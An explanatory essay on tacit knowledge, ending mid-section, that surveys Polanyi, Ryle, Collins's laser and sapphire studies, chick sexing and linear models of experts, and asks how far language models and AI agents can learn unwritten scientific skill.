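# Tacit knowledge in experts and AI models: how deep it is, and whether it can be rederived or recovered by experiment

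## What tacit knowledge is and what the dispute is about

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person or a system shows in what they do but has not stated, or cannot state, in full. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. Most people who learned as children can balance and turn, but few can explain how. To turn left, a rider first turns the handlebar slightly to the right, which moves the wheels out from under the body and tips the bicycle to the left, and then steers into the curve. Engineers call this counter-steering. When Wilbur Wright asked dozens of riders how they turned left, almost all said they turned the handlebar to the left, and none described the whole sequence correctly when first asked, though they all did it daily. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (Fahmi, Ilvonen and colleagues, 2026) lists counter-steering among the reasons why a bicycle robot is harder to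 control than one with legs.

Doctors reading an X-ray, technicians getting a difficult instrument to work and scientists choosing their next experiment all seem to have tacit knowledge. The dispute is about how much this knowledge contains and whether others could acquire it without help from the people who have it. AI has made these questions matter in practice, because AI models learn largely from what people have written down.

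### Polanyi, Ryle and Collins

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the subject its name and its slogan, "we can know more than we can tell", which comes from his book *The Tacit Dimension*. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critical paper on later work in the field, points out that the slogan does not make clear in what sense we cannot tell what we know. The knowledge may be impossible to put into words, or it may only be impossible to tell all of it at one time.

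*Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) explains the idea through two kinds of awareness. A cyclist attends to staying up and getting somewhere (focal awareness) and relies on many small muscular acts without attending to them (subsidiary awareness). Switching attention to the muscular acts spoils the performance. Polanyi accepted that motion studies could identify some of the acts that make up a skill, and that this could help in training. But a pupil given a list of the acts would still have to discover how to coordinate them, which the teacher was unable to explain.

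His best-known illustration is a formula. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, wrote out the rule for staying upright: at speed *v* and with an angle of imbalance *α*, steer towards the side of the lean, into a curve whose radius *r* is proportional to *v*²/*α*. School mechanics is enough to derive it. Gravity tips a leaning bicycle further over, the turn pushes it back up, and the two effects cancel when

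tan *α* = *v*² / (*g r*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For small angles, in radians, that gives *r* ≈ *v*²/(*gα*). At 5 metres per second a lean of 5 degrees calls for a curve of about 29 metres' radius, and a lean of 10 degrees for about 15 metres. Nobody learns to ride by taking this to heart. Such knowledge, Polanyi wrote, is "ineffectual, unless known tacitly". The formula is also a thin description of riding. It gives the curve that holds a lean steady, with nothing about how fast to move the handlebar or about the counter-steer that starts the turn.

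Two decades earlier, in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) had drawn a related distinction between knowing that something is the case and knowing how to do something. He argued that no stock of facts amounts to a skill. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly because he cannot see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Ryle also argued that if every intelligent act required the person first to consider a rule intelligently, that considering would require a further rule, and so on in a regress, so no act could ever begin. He thought it always possible in principle to state why a skilled person tends to succeed, which is a more optimistic view than Polanyi's slogan, but he held that the statement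 would not make anyone skilled.

Philosophers still argue over this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out the replies of the "intellectualists", who hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. They answer the regress argument by saying that people can use facts without contemplating them, as when someone leaving a room turns the doorknob while thinking about something else. They have more trouble with the case of a non-swimmer whose instructor points at a swimmer and says, truly, that this is a way she could swim too. She now knows a true proposition about how to swim, but she still cannot swim. Intellectualists usually reply that she does not know the proposition in a practical way, and critics suspect that knowing it in a practical way is just know-how. Both sides have to explain how a person can have a true statement of a skill and be unable to perform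 it.

The sociologist Harry Collins came to the subject by studying how laboratories in the 1970s learned to build the TEA laser, then a new type. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he divides Polanyi's single notion into three.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that goes unsaid for no deep reason. Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the listener needs to hear. Collins (2001) describes experimenters who focus on different variables, so one does not know what to mention and the other does not know what to ask. He also describes a visitor to a laboratory who picks up an important habit without either party noticing. In the laser case, it mattered that one electrical lead was short. Scientists who copied a working design also copied the short lead, and did not know why their lasers worked. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this is an odd thing to call knowledge,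 since apparently nobody knew it; the short lead was a feature of the copying. The objection is fair, but anyone working from the published papers faced the same practical difficulty.

Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge held in the body, and the standard example is balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks science can in principle describe this knowledge, but the limits of human bodies keep us from using the description. He remarks that no human can ride by following Polanyi's formula, but a robot with much faster reactions might.

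Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, as the rules of a language do, and a person acquires it by living among the people who share it. In Collins's example of a master baker, a machine can take over much of the work but can't judge how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. The description of his 2010 book at Chicago Reference classes cycling as partly somatic and partly collective, because keeping upright depends on the body, while guessing whether a driver at a junction will give way depends on local custom.

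Collins holds that people can in principle make the relational and somatic kinds explicit, but not the collective kind, "as far as we can foresee". He also observes that the three kinds mostly occur together and feel alike to the person who lacks them. A learner's impression that something cannot be explained is therefore weak evidence that it can't be.

### Three questions that people run together

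Some definitions settle the dispute in advance. The entry *Tacit Knowledge* on LessWrong, a discussion forum, defines the term as knowledge that "can't properly be transmitted" through spoken or written instruction. The broader definition also includes knowledge that experts merely have not stated, so it leaves open whether the expert can state the knowledge, how complex it is, and how someone else could get it without the expert. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

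Articulation means putting a skill into words or rules that another person can use. Experts may fail at it without noticing. Wright's riders confidently gave a wrong answer, as one would expect from the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to overestimate how well one can explain how something works. People can also fail to articulate something very simple, as in an experiment that Polanyi himself relied on. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon showed signs of anticipating the shock when a shock syllable appeared, yet could not identify those syllables when questioned. Polanyi took this as striking confirmation of tacit knowing, but everything the participants had learned could be written down as a short list of syllables, just as the secret of the laser lead can be stated in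 one sentence.

Knowledge like this is shallow, in the sense that a short rule or a few cues can reproduce the skill, even if its holder cannot state the rule. A cue is an observable feature used to make a judgement. Recognising a face seems to depend on far more, although witnesses are as unable to explain how they do it as the participants in the shock experiment were to explain their own judgements. Polanyi reports that the British police used a file of 550 facial characteristics, from which a witness picked the closest eyes, lips and chin, and that the resulting picture was still only one clue among others.

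The balance formula is the reverse case, because anyone can write it on one line but no beginner can ride a bicycle by following it. Ryle's bad chess player can likewise state the maxims of the game but can't play well by following them.

A piece of knowledge is rederivable if someone can obtain it by reasoning from public theory and facts, with no new observations and no access to the expert. Polanyi's formula is clearly rederivable. Engineers have made a lot of progress by reasoning from theory. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (2026) traces how early work on simplified equations of bicycle motion led to machines that balance by steering. But *CycleRL* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that controllers built on a physical model are very sensitive to errors in its parameters, and an engineer cannot deduce the mass or tyre friction of a particular bicycle by reasoning alone.

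Liu and colleagues used trial and error instead. Knowledge is recoverable by experiment if someone can obtain it by trying things and observing the results. The effort and expense depend on the number, price and speed of the trials. Their controller practised in a simulator, in rides of up to 64 seconds that ended early if the bicycle leaned more than 45 degrees. They varied the bicycle's mass, friction and starting lean between rides so that the controller would not depend on one exact machine. It kept its balance in 99.90% of simulated tests, and then worked on a real bicycle. Nobody showed it how to ride, but the simulator already contained the physics and let it fall with almost no consequences. A skill whose trials take months, or put patients at risk, would be much harder to recover this way. The experiment also produced a neural network that can ride, but no explanation of how to ride,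 so recovering a skill is not the same as articulating it.

More ambitious stunts needed more help. Fahmi and colleagues trained their robot to jump onto tables up to a metre high by rewarding it for reaching set points, and it succeeded 94% of the time. For front flips, they had it imitate a reference motion, because it is often impractical to design a reward that gets a robot to learn a flip without one.

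Trial and error requires a way to score the trials. Ground truth is a direct and correct measure of success, such as a checked proof, a won game or a measured yield. A proxy is a measurable substitute that only partly agrees with success, such as an expert's rating. The same measurement can be either, depending on the goal. Liu and colleagues rewarded their controller for every moment it stayed up, which is close to ground truth for balance but only a proxy for riding. To keep the controller from learning just to stand still, they gave three times as much weight to holding the right speed and five times as much to holding the right direction. Proxies matter most where ground truth comes late or never. The obvious example is research judgement, which many researchers call taste: the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. The worth of a research question may not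 be clear for years.

### Language models and agents

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers, that developers train to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. It learns facts this way, and the patterns people follow when they argue, write programs or reason through a diagnosis on paper. It can learn what nobody wrote down only indirectly, if at all.

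Much scientific knowledge may be missing from the published record. Georgescu and Narayanamurti, in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, start from an index of some 170 million publications, only about 35% of which are open to all readers. Laboratory notebooks and technical reports are less accessible still, and some of what researchers know, especially about what failed, exists only in their memories. They repeat a scientist's remark to Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove that its authors did the work, but never enough for anyone else to do it. They grant, however, that some of what is missing is information nobody bothered to record, which makes it relational in Collins's sense and fairly easy to supply.

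Reinforcement learning adds a second way to learn. The model makes attempts, each attempt is scored, and the training procedure adjusts the model's numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This is how the simulated bicycle learned to stay up, and it can teach a model things that no text contains, provided that something can score the attempts. An AI agent is a model that works in a loop with tools. It can run a program, search for information or operate an instrument, then look at the result and choose its next step. An agent can therefore run its own experiments as well as read about other people's. Models also have tacit knowledge by the definition given at the start, since they do things that they have not explained and perhaps cannot explain.

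Four positions have formed on how deep tacit knowledge goes and how an outsider might get it:

- Expertise lives in bodies and communities, and a learner gets the core of it only by practising among people who already have it.
- Much unspoken expertise is shallow, and a short rule or a handful of cues would do about as well as the expert who cannot state them.
- A strong enough reasoner could rederive what experts know from public theory and facts, without watching them or running new trials.
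- An AI model could recover the knowledge through well-chosen experiments, wherever it can afford enough trials and has a good enough measure of success.

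## The view that expertise lives in bodies and communities

People who hold the first position accept that experts can say a good deal about their work, but argue that this helps only someone who already has part of the skill. They think the skill itself comes from practice, usually alongside people who have mastered it. The case for this view began with a philosophical argument about rules.

### Why a rule needs a skilled user

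Step by step, Ryle's regress argument runs like this:

1. Suppose that every intelligent act consists in considering a rule and applying it.
2. People can apply a rule well or badly. They may pick one that does not fit the situation, or pick the right one and misuse it.
3. Applying a rule well is therefore an intelligent act in its own right.
4. By the first step, that act needs another rule, about how to apply the first, and someone has to apply that one well too.
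5. The series never ends, so nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.

People do act intelligently, so the supposition must be false. Ryle compared it to a world where nobody has any money and everyone hopes to get some by borrowing.

He adapted a second version from Lewis Carroll. A pupil accepts that all metals conduct electricity and that copper is a metal, but does not see that copper must conduct electricity. The teacher adds that if those two statements are true, then copper conducts. The pupil accepts this too and still draws no conclusion. The teacher can keep adding statements, but this only gives the pupil more statements to accept. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference means being able to make the inference.

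Intellectualists reply that the regress never starts if people can use facts without contemplating them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* gives Ryle's defenders an answer. If something in a person brings up the right rule at the right moment without intelligence, that mechanism is already doing what the rule was supposed to explain, and the rule seems unnecessary. Intellectualists retort that Ryle has the same problem, because using know-how would seem to require more know-how.

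A computer shows one way the regress can stop. A program is a list of instructions, but the processor's circuits carry out the most basic operations without further instructions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Carlotta Pavese models practical knowledge on programs, so that grasping a task practically means breaking it into steps one can already perform. On this view, the same rules can capture a skill for one system and be useless to another. Polanyi's formula, for example, might capture the skill for a fast robot but be useless to a human beginner.

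So the regress argument shows that statements alone make nobody skilled, but it leaves open whether a machine can have the skill. The bicycle controller that Liu and colleagues trained, for example, steers using the numbers in a neural network, without any sentences about steering. Ryle thought people learn skills through exercises that a teacher corrects, which is similar to how developers train such networks. But he distinguished this training from drill. A trainer can drill a circus seal into complicated tricks, whereas a trained recruit learns to recognise and correct his own mistakes. The regress argument cannot settle whether a network is more like the seal or the recruit, because that depends on what the network does in situations it has not met before.

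### Experts who do not follow rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, and his brother Stuart applied a related argument to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. To build these programs, engineers interviewed specialists, wrote down their rules and had a computer apply them. *From Socrates to Expert Systems* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1986) attributes the programs' limits to a mistaken view of expertise and describes five stages of skill: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. A novice follows explicit rules, while an expert has met so many particular situations that the right response comes at once. For instance, a learner driver may begin by changing gear at a set speed, and after some years no longer think about gears.

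On this account, the engineers were asking experts for rules the experts no longer used. Dreyfus made the same argument about medicine, and called intuitive judgement "the hallmark of expertise". He said experts do stop to think when they have time, but to improve their intuition rather than replace it.

Dreyfus (1998), in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, added that expertise might amount to a huge number of special cases, so extracting its rules would never end. His example was a draughts program that could compete with a good amateur but, after 35 years of work, still could not match an expert. But in 2007 a team at the University of Alberta solved draughts, proving by computer that perfect play on both sides ends in a draw. The team relied mostly on exhaustive search and did not extract the rules of human masters. Even if Dreyfus was right about how masters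 play, he may have been wrong about what a machine needs to beat them.

His account also relies heavily on what being an expert feels like. Someone who answers instantly, with no sense of following a rule, may still give the same answers as a simple rule. The only way to find out is to compare the expert's judgements with the rule's.

Most of the argument does not apply to neural networks. Dreyfus and Dreyfus contrasted two schools of AI, one that manipulated symbols by logic and one that simulated neurons and learned from examples. Language models come from the second school, and a network trained on a vast number of cases is fairly close to the brothers' picture of an expert. They worried, though, that networks might not generalise as people do, because a network might not treat the same situations as similar.

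### Two laboratory studies

Philosophers had argued that skill cannot be passed on in statements alone. Collins studied what happened when competent scientists tried to learn a skill from papers. His first case was the TEA laser. Gas lasers give more power at higher pressure, but the electric discharge that drives them then tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory avoided this by firing very short pulses across the laser instead of along it, and announced the result in 1970. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) found seven British laboratories that had built such a laser or were trying to by the summer of 1971. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at five laboratories in North America.

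The laser was not large, and its equipment cost only £500 to £2,000. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. But nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff with a group whose laser worked. Respondents twice described failing to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one.

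Visits often failed too, because the successful groups did not know which features mattered. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, explain how the short lead came about. The laser needed a capacitor about the size of a car battery, which anyone working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand on the bench. Groups with a working laser hung it upside down in a frame just above the top electrode. This kept the connecting lead short and its inductance (its opposition to sudden changes in current) low.

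The electrodes, by contrast, needed less precision than one source laboratory had suggested. That laboratory supplied equations for their curved shape and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. Another laboratory tried to do so and failed, losing perhaps six months and £2,000. Electrodes that a third laboratory filed roughly to shape from templates worked perfectly well, as did the lengths of aluminium banister rail that an American group used.

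The study is good evidence that the papers of the time were not enough and that contact with a successful group helped. It is weaker evidence about why, because the scientists were competing and some withheld information. One said he always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". They wrote the early articles mainly to claim priority. A later article gave far more detail, including scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American laboratory set out to build from it, though it first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances. Collins also accepted that someone might reinvent the laser without reading anything. A British and a French laboratory had been no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version.

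His second case involved less rivalry. A group at Moscow State University had been reporting for about 20 years that sapphire had an extraordinarily high quality factor, or *Q*, a measure of how long an object rings after being struck. For a vibration of frequency *f*,

*Q* = π *f τ*,

where *τ* is the time the vibration takes to shrink to about 37% of its starting size. The Russians reported values up to 400 million. At 40,000 vibrations a second, which is typical of the small crystals they used, that means a *τ* of about 53 minutes. As Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, recounts, nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million, or under seven minutes. Physicists wanted the material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, so they needed to know whether the Russian figure was right.

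The experimenter hangs a crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and watches the vibration die away. Almost any fault in the thread, the clamp or the vacuum drains energy and lowers the measured *Q*. In the summer of 1998 a group from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian experimenter, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow, but they did not get a high *Q*. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group tried 20 arrangements of the suspension over three weeks without getting a *Q* above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and found that the crystal was worse than he had said. He came back with another in June 1999, and after 90 hours in the laboratory over a week they measured a *Q* above 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

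Several habits changed along the way:

| Part of the work | Glasgow's earlier practice | After watching Checkhov |
|---|---|---|
| Thread | Steel piano wire | Very fine Chinese silk |
| Length of the suspension | Long, as in a full-size detector | As short as possible |
| Grease on the thread | A commercial laboratory grease | Lard, or grease from the experimenter's skin |
| Pumping out the air | About two and a half hours before each run | Half that, saving the best vacuum for final runs |
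| When to accept a value | After a morning of similar readings | After days of tiny adjustments |

Everything in the table is now in writing, and some of it was before the visits. A 1985 book by the Russian group recommended pork fat and included a diagram of a very short suspension, although a reader could easily have taken the diagram as schematic. A reader also could not tell from the text which of a hundred details decided the result. Other details can't be put into words at all. The right amount of grease has no standard term, and one Glasgow experimenter judged it by looking at the faint band the thread left on the crystal.

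Those details could still be found by experiment, because too much or too little grease lowers the measured *Q*. Since most mistakes lower the *Q* and very few raise it, an experimenter can keep adjusting until it stops rising. The Russians had found by trial and error that other kinds of silk did worse. Collins also mentions an Australian group that reported an independent replication in July 1999, using tungsten wire, so the collaboration that worked for Glasgow was evidently not the only way to replicate the result.

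Contact also gave the Glasgow group confidence. After a few days in Moscow they were convinced that the Russian result was real, though they had seen no high readings there, and this conviction kept them trying through most of a year of failure. Another physicist told Collins that a helium–neon laser takes so much patience to start that nobody would believe it could work without already knowing that it did. A reader who trusts a paper can get some of the same confidence from it. Collins suggested that authors help by reporting how many attempts a result first took and how many it takes now.

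Collins replies that writing comes too late to help at the frontier of research. Collins and Thorne agree that people eventually put this sort of knowledge into words, as they did with inductance, but by then researchers have moved on to new work with new unspoken details. On this view, the written record of an active science always lags behind its practice, even if each detail of that practice could be written down.

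### The conversations that models do not join

Collins and Thorne make this argument about language models. Their main example is a survey in which Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a university physics professor. The paper claimed that standard detectors, which send light through tubes emptied of air, could not detect the waves. One respondent praised its clear figures and said the author knew how to write a scientific paper, but they all recognised it as fringe science and chose not to pursue it.

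Their reasons included its style and its resemblance to older attacks on relativity. They had also never heard of the author, who had few accomplishments, or the journal, whose authors mostly cited one another. Collins added that their training had taught them which journals to read. Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn to make judgements like these mostly by talking in small groups of people who trust each other, and that models have no access to those conversations.

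Some of the physicists' reasons could be checked without hearing any conversation. A model with a search tool can look up an author's publications and count who cites whom. Collins and Thorne reply that nobody can say where to draw the line, for example on how much self-citation is too much. Their own paper, which cites Collins heavily, might fail such a test. They accept that a model could arrive at similar criteria from text alone, but say that physicists would be uneasy about relying on them, because statistics drawn from past writing count against every new idea. Physicists sometimes make exceptions. They gave a proper hearing to Joe Weber, a respected figure who claimed to have a far more sensitive detector than anyone believed possible. But Collins and Thorne do not report giving the fringe paper to a model, so their survey shows how physicists decide but does not show whether a model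 would decide differently.

They did run a different kind of test. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three boxes, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a swap. Swapping doubles the chance of winning the car. In April 2025 they gave 20 models a version in which the players have survived an apocalypse. All 20 models recommended swapping, while all ten people whose answers they kept considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

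The result is neat, but the comparison was slightly uneven because the researchers had first explained the ordinary puzzle and its solution to the human participants, which made the apocalypse stand out as the one new element. The researchers also expected models to handle the altered puzzle within a year or two, once people had written about it, and they take this as a sign that models improve because human writing improves. That prediction is hard to prove wrong, since a later model's better answer would fit it equally well if the model had become better at reasoning.

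Results in mathematics count against the broader claim that models fail on questions the written record doesn't discuss. Georgescu and Narayanamurti note that language models have solved some of the well-known problems collected by Paul Erdős. Collins and Thorne allow for this, since they expect computers to do well in what they call hypernormal science, where researchers agree so completely on methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. But the claim can be tested only if there is a way to identify hypernormal fields in advance. Otherwise, every machine success could be taken as proof that the field was hypernormal.

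### What published papers leave out

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make a different argument in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They say that a model trained on papers learns only what scientists publish, which leaves out practical know-how and failures. Their example is the search for solid electrolytes, materials that would replace the liquid in a battery. People who work on them know which recipes tend to produce unwanted by-products that the published method does not mention, and which conductivity readings come from the shape of the sample rather than the material. Several laboratories may also have tried a family of materials and given up on it without anyone publishing a negative result.

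More papers of the same kind will not fill these gaps, and neither will better search, since a search tool cannot find what nobody recorded. This argument is stronger than a general claim that some knowledge cannot be put into words, because it specifies what is missing, and it also suggests a remedy. Bisht and colleagues cite Polanyi for the view that such knowledge cannot be put into statements, but they also propose annotated videos of laboratory work, public records of failed experiments and training in simulators. If those would help, much of the missing knowledge can be recorded. A program trained on unpublished failed syntheses has already outdone experienced chemists at choosing reaction conditions, which also suggests that much of it can be recorded. Trials with novices can also measure how far written help from a model can take a beginner at the bench.

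An AI agent with access to a laboratory could also learn from its own mistakes. It could run a published recipe, find the by-product and record it, and its log might be more complete than any journal. Bisht and colleagues do not rule this out, but they answer that experiments are slow. In mathematics a proof checker returns a result within seconds, and they do not dispute that AI can work on its own there. Calculating whether a new material is stable takes hours and gives only a proxy, and making the material can take months. The AI system GNoME predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, of which other researchers had independently made 736 by the time it was published. Nobody had tried to make most of them, so this is not a failure rate, but it shows how far prediction had got ahead of laboratory work.

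AI agents may also fail to learn from results they have access to. Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 runs by AI agents on scientific tasks, in which the agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases. Georgescu and Narayanamurti expect that robots will have to practise manual work in the laboratory, much as doctoral students do, and add that Collins has made the same point. A robot that learned this way would support the claim that skill comes from practice, but would also show that the practising body need not be human.

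On the role of community, Bisht and colleagues argue that science works more because scientists correct one another than because individual scientists are unbiased, and that consulting several models gives little of the same benefit. They asked 12 models from four companies to read papers and propose new hypotheses. On a similarity scale where 1 means essentially the same, answers about materials science from different companies' models scored 0.64, against 0.72 for repeated answers from a single model. Taking ten hypotheses from ten models instead of one raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6. These figures show that the models resemble each other, but they do not show that scientists are more varied, because they do not measure how much ten human readers of the same paper would have differed.

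Communities also decide what counts as success, and experiments help least with this. An outsider can test whether a laser works or measure how long a crystal rings, but no instrument can show whether the physicists were right to ignore the fringe paper. A model could learn their standards by watching how they react, but only if they let it into the discussion. Collins and Thorne think this is technically possible now that models handle speech, and they can imagine a model joining a group of physicists as Collins did. But they doubt that listening would be enough. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and could follow their science, but he and Thorne think he still lacked something the physicists had, because he had never served an apprenticeship in physics as a whole.

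## The view that much unspoken expertise is simple

People who hold this view doubt that a skill must be complicated just because it takes years to learn and its holder cannot explain it. Learning may be slow because nobody tells the beginner where to look. An expert may rely on a few cues and combine them in a simple way without realising it. Researchers can test this without asking experts to explain themselves by writing down a short rule, applying it to cases that experts have also judged, and comparing the results.

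### Sexing day-old chicks

Egg producers want to remove male chicks before spending money on feeding them, but obvious sex differences such as the cock's comb appear only after about a month. Until then the main sign is a bump the size of a pinhead inside the bird's vent. A professional sexer squeezes the vent open, looks for about half a second and drops the chick into a tray. Professionals can sex up to 1,000 birds an hour with more than 98% accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that experts often claim to have no idea how they decide.

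Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tested how much of the skill of sexing chicks they could put on one sheet of paper. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the part that mattered in 18 pictures. In the circled areas, they noticed a bump that was rounded in males and flat or hollow in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch of the difference. Five other professionals, with 24 years' experience on average, could not remember ever seeing such a diagram. They had learned by sexing live birds while an expert checked their work, and thought the job meant learning many types. One said there were 45 for each sex, and another had heard that there were over a thousand.

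The sheet took about a minute to read. Its instructions were to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between their ends or just above. A round, full swelling meant a male, and a pointed or flat one meant a female. Students and academics with no experience sorted the 18 pictures, nine of each sex, without being told which answers were right. Those at one university then read the sheet and sorted the pictures again. The five professionals sorted the same pictures.

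| Group | Correct, all pictures counted equally | Correct, weighted by how common each type is |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people before reading the sheet | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| The same people afterwards | 84% | 89.8% |
| Five professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Practice did not cause the improvement. At a second university, 16 people sorted the pictures twice without the sheet, and their accuracy fell from 59% to 54%.

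After the instruction, the trainees also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. This suggests that both groups were now using the same feature.

The comparison put the professionals at a disadvantage, however. The pictures came from early 1940s articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types. In one picture, the camera angle made a hollow area look rounded, and all five professionals got it wrong. With a live chick, they could have pressed and released the bump to see its shape change. Their best accuracy at work averaged 99.4%.

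The professionals said they had reached 95% accuracy in two or three months but needed between two and six years to reach their best, mainly because some types are so rare. One male type accounted for only 0.58% of males in a large sample, so even a fast sexer would meet about three an hour. A simple rule covered most of the birds, but it would not have been enough to make a living at one 1960s hatchery, which paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake. At 99.4% accuracy a sexer would earn about 78 cents per hundred birds there, while someone at the trainees' 89.8% would lose about $2.67.

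The rule was also much easier to use than to find. Biederman had looked at the same pictures on and off for almost 20 years without working out the difference, and breeders had kept chickens for centuries before Japanese researchers found a way to tell the chicks apart in the late 1920s. A skill can be simple and still be very hard to discover without an expert to show where to look.

### Soybean diseases: an early test of learned rules

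A computer can look for the rule instead. In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two ways of getting rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. In the first, plant pathologists stated which symptoms and growing conditions pointed to each disease. In the second, a program searched several hundred diagnosed cases for conditions that fitted the cases of one disease and excluded the rest. Both methods produced if-then rules that a person could read and correct.

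On new cases, the program's rules ranked the right disease first about 97% of the time, compared with about 72% for the rules the experts had stated. This fits other evidence that experts leave things out when they describe their work. It also suggests that the diagnoses were simpler than the experts' account of them, at least once people had chosen which symptoms to record.

The study is now of historical interest, because learning from examples has long been routine. Its data became a standard test for new programs, but in more than one version. *Soybean Disease Diagnosis* (1992), a researcher's note, compares two of these versions with the 1980 paper and discusses how they differ. Later results on "the soybean data" therefore do not exactly repeat the original comparison.

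### Statistical models of experts

Many professional judgements involve combining several cues into a single estimate. The simplest way to do this by formula is a linear model, which multiplies each cue *x* by a fixed weight *b* and adds up the results:

prediction = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *bₖxₖ*

Researchers usually choose the weights that best predict known outcomes, but they can also choose the weights that best predict a particular expert's judgements. This requires a record of those judgements, but no outcomes and no explanation from the expert. Psychologists call replacing the expert with such a model "bootstrapping". The method turns past decisions into an explicit rule, much as language models can now turn them into written guidance.

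*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tried this with 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated how likely 861 psychiatric patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on their scores on 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on the pattern among the scores, so adding the scores up should have been a poor substitute for looking at them together.

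The clinicians' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses. The models of the clinicians averaged 0.31, and 86% of them were more accurate than the clinician they imitated. When Goldberg built each model from only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, the models were still more accurate than their clinicians in 72% of comparisons. A formula that added three of the scores and subtracted two others had a correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best clinician.

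A model of a clinician can outperform the clinician because people are inconsistent. Tired or distracted clinicians may rate the same profile differently on different days, whereas the model always applies the same weights. Averaging many people's ratings also removes much of this random variation. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians, the panel scored 0.35 and a model of the panel scored 0.33. So the panel seems to have known slightly more than the weighted sum captured.

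Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, asked whether the experts' weights mattered. He and Corrigan put the cues on a common scale and gave each a random weight, fixing only the direction in which it counted. They also tried equal weights. They measured how well each model's predictions correlated with the actual outcome.

| What people had to predict | Average judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
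|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's clinicians) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings of students by their teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| The value of ellipses in an artificial task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

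Equal weights beat the models of the judges every time, and random weights did about as well as those models on average. The exact weights make little difference because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to give similar results. For example, if *X* and *Y* are two unrelated cues on the same scale, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.80. The models therefore did not succeed by capturing a subtle sense of how much each cue matters.

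The ellipses also show why a good fit is weak evidence of how people think. The experimenters had given each ellipse a value of *ij* + *jk* + *ik*, where *i*, *j* and *k* stood for its size, shape and greyness. Every term in this formula multiplies two features, yet adding the three features gave almost the same ranking. A linear model may likewise predict an expert's answers even when the expert reaches them in a quite different way.

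Dawes knew of one published case in which experts had beaten their models. Loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, and were right 74% of the time, against 72% for their models. Goldberg later rescaled some heavily skewed ratios and found that 72% of the models then beat their officers. A single ratio, of assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly.

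### The lens model equation

To estimate how much an expert knows beyond a simple rule, psychologists use a framework called the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik. He pictured people as seeing the world through a set of imperfect cues, as if through a lens. Researchers fit one linear model to the outcomes and another to the expert's judgements, using the same cues for both. The expert's accuracy is then

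*r* = *G* · *Re* · *Rs* + *C* · √(1 − *Re*²) · √(1 − *Rs*²)

The symbols are all correlations:

- *r* is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between the judgements and the actual outcomes.
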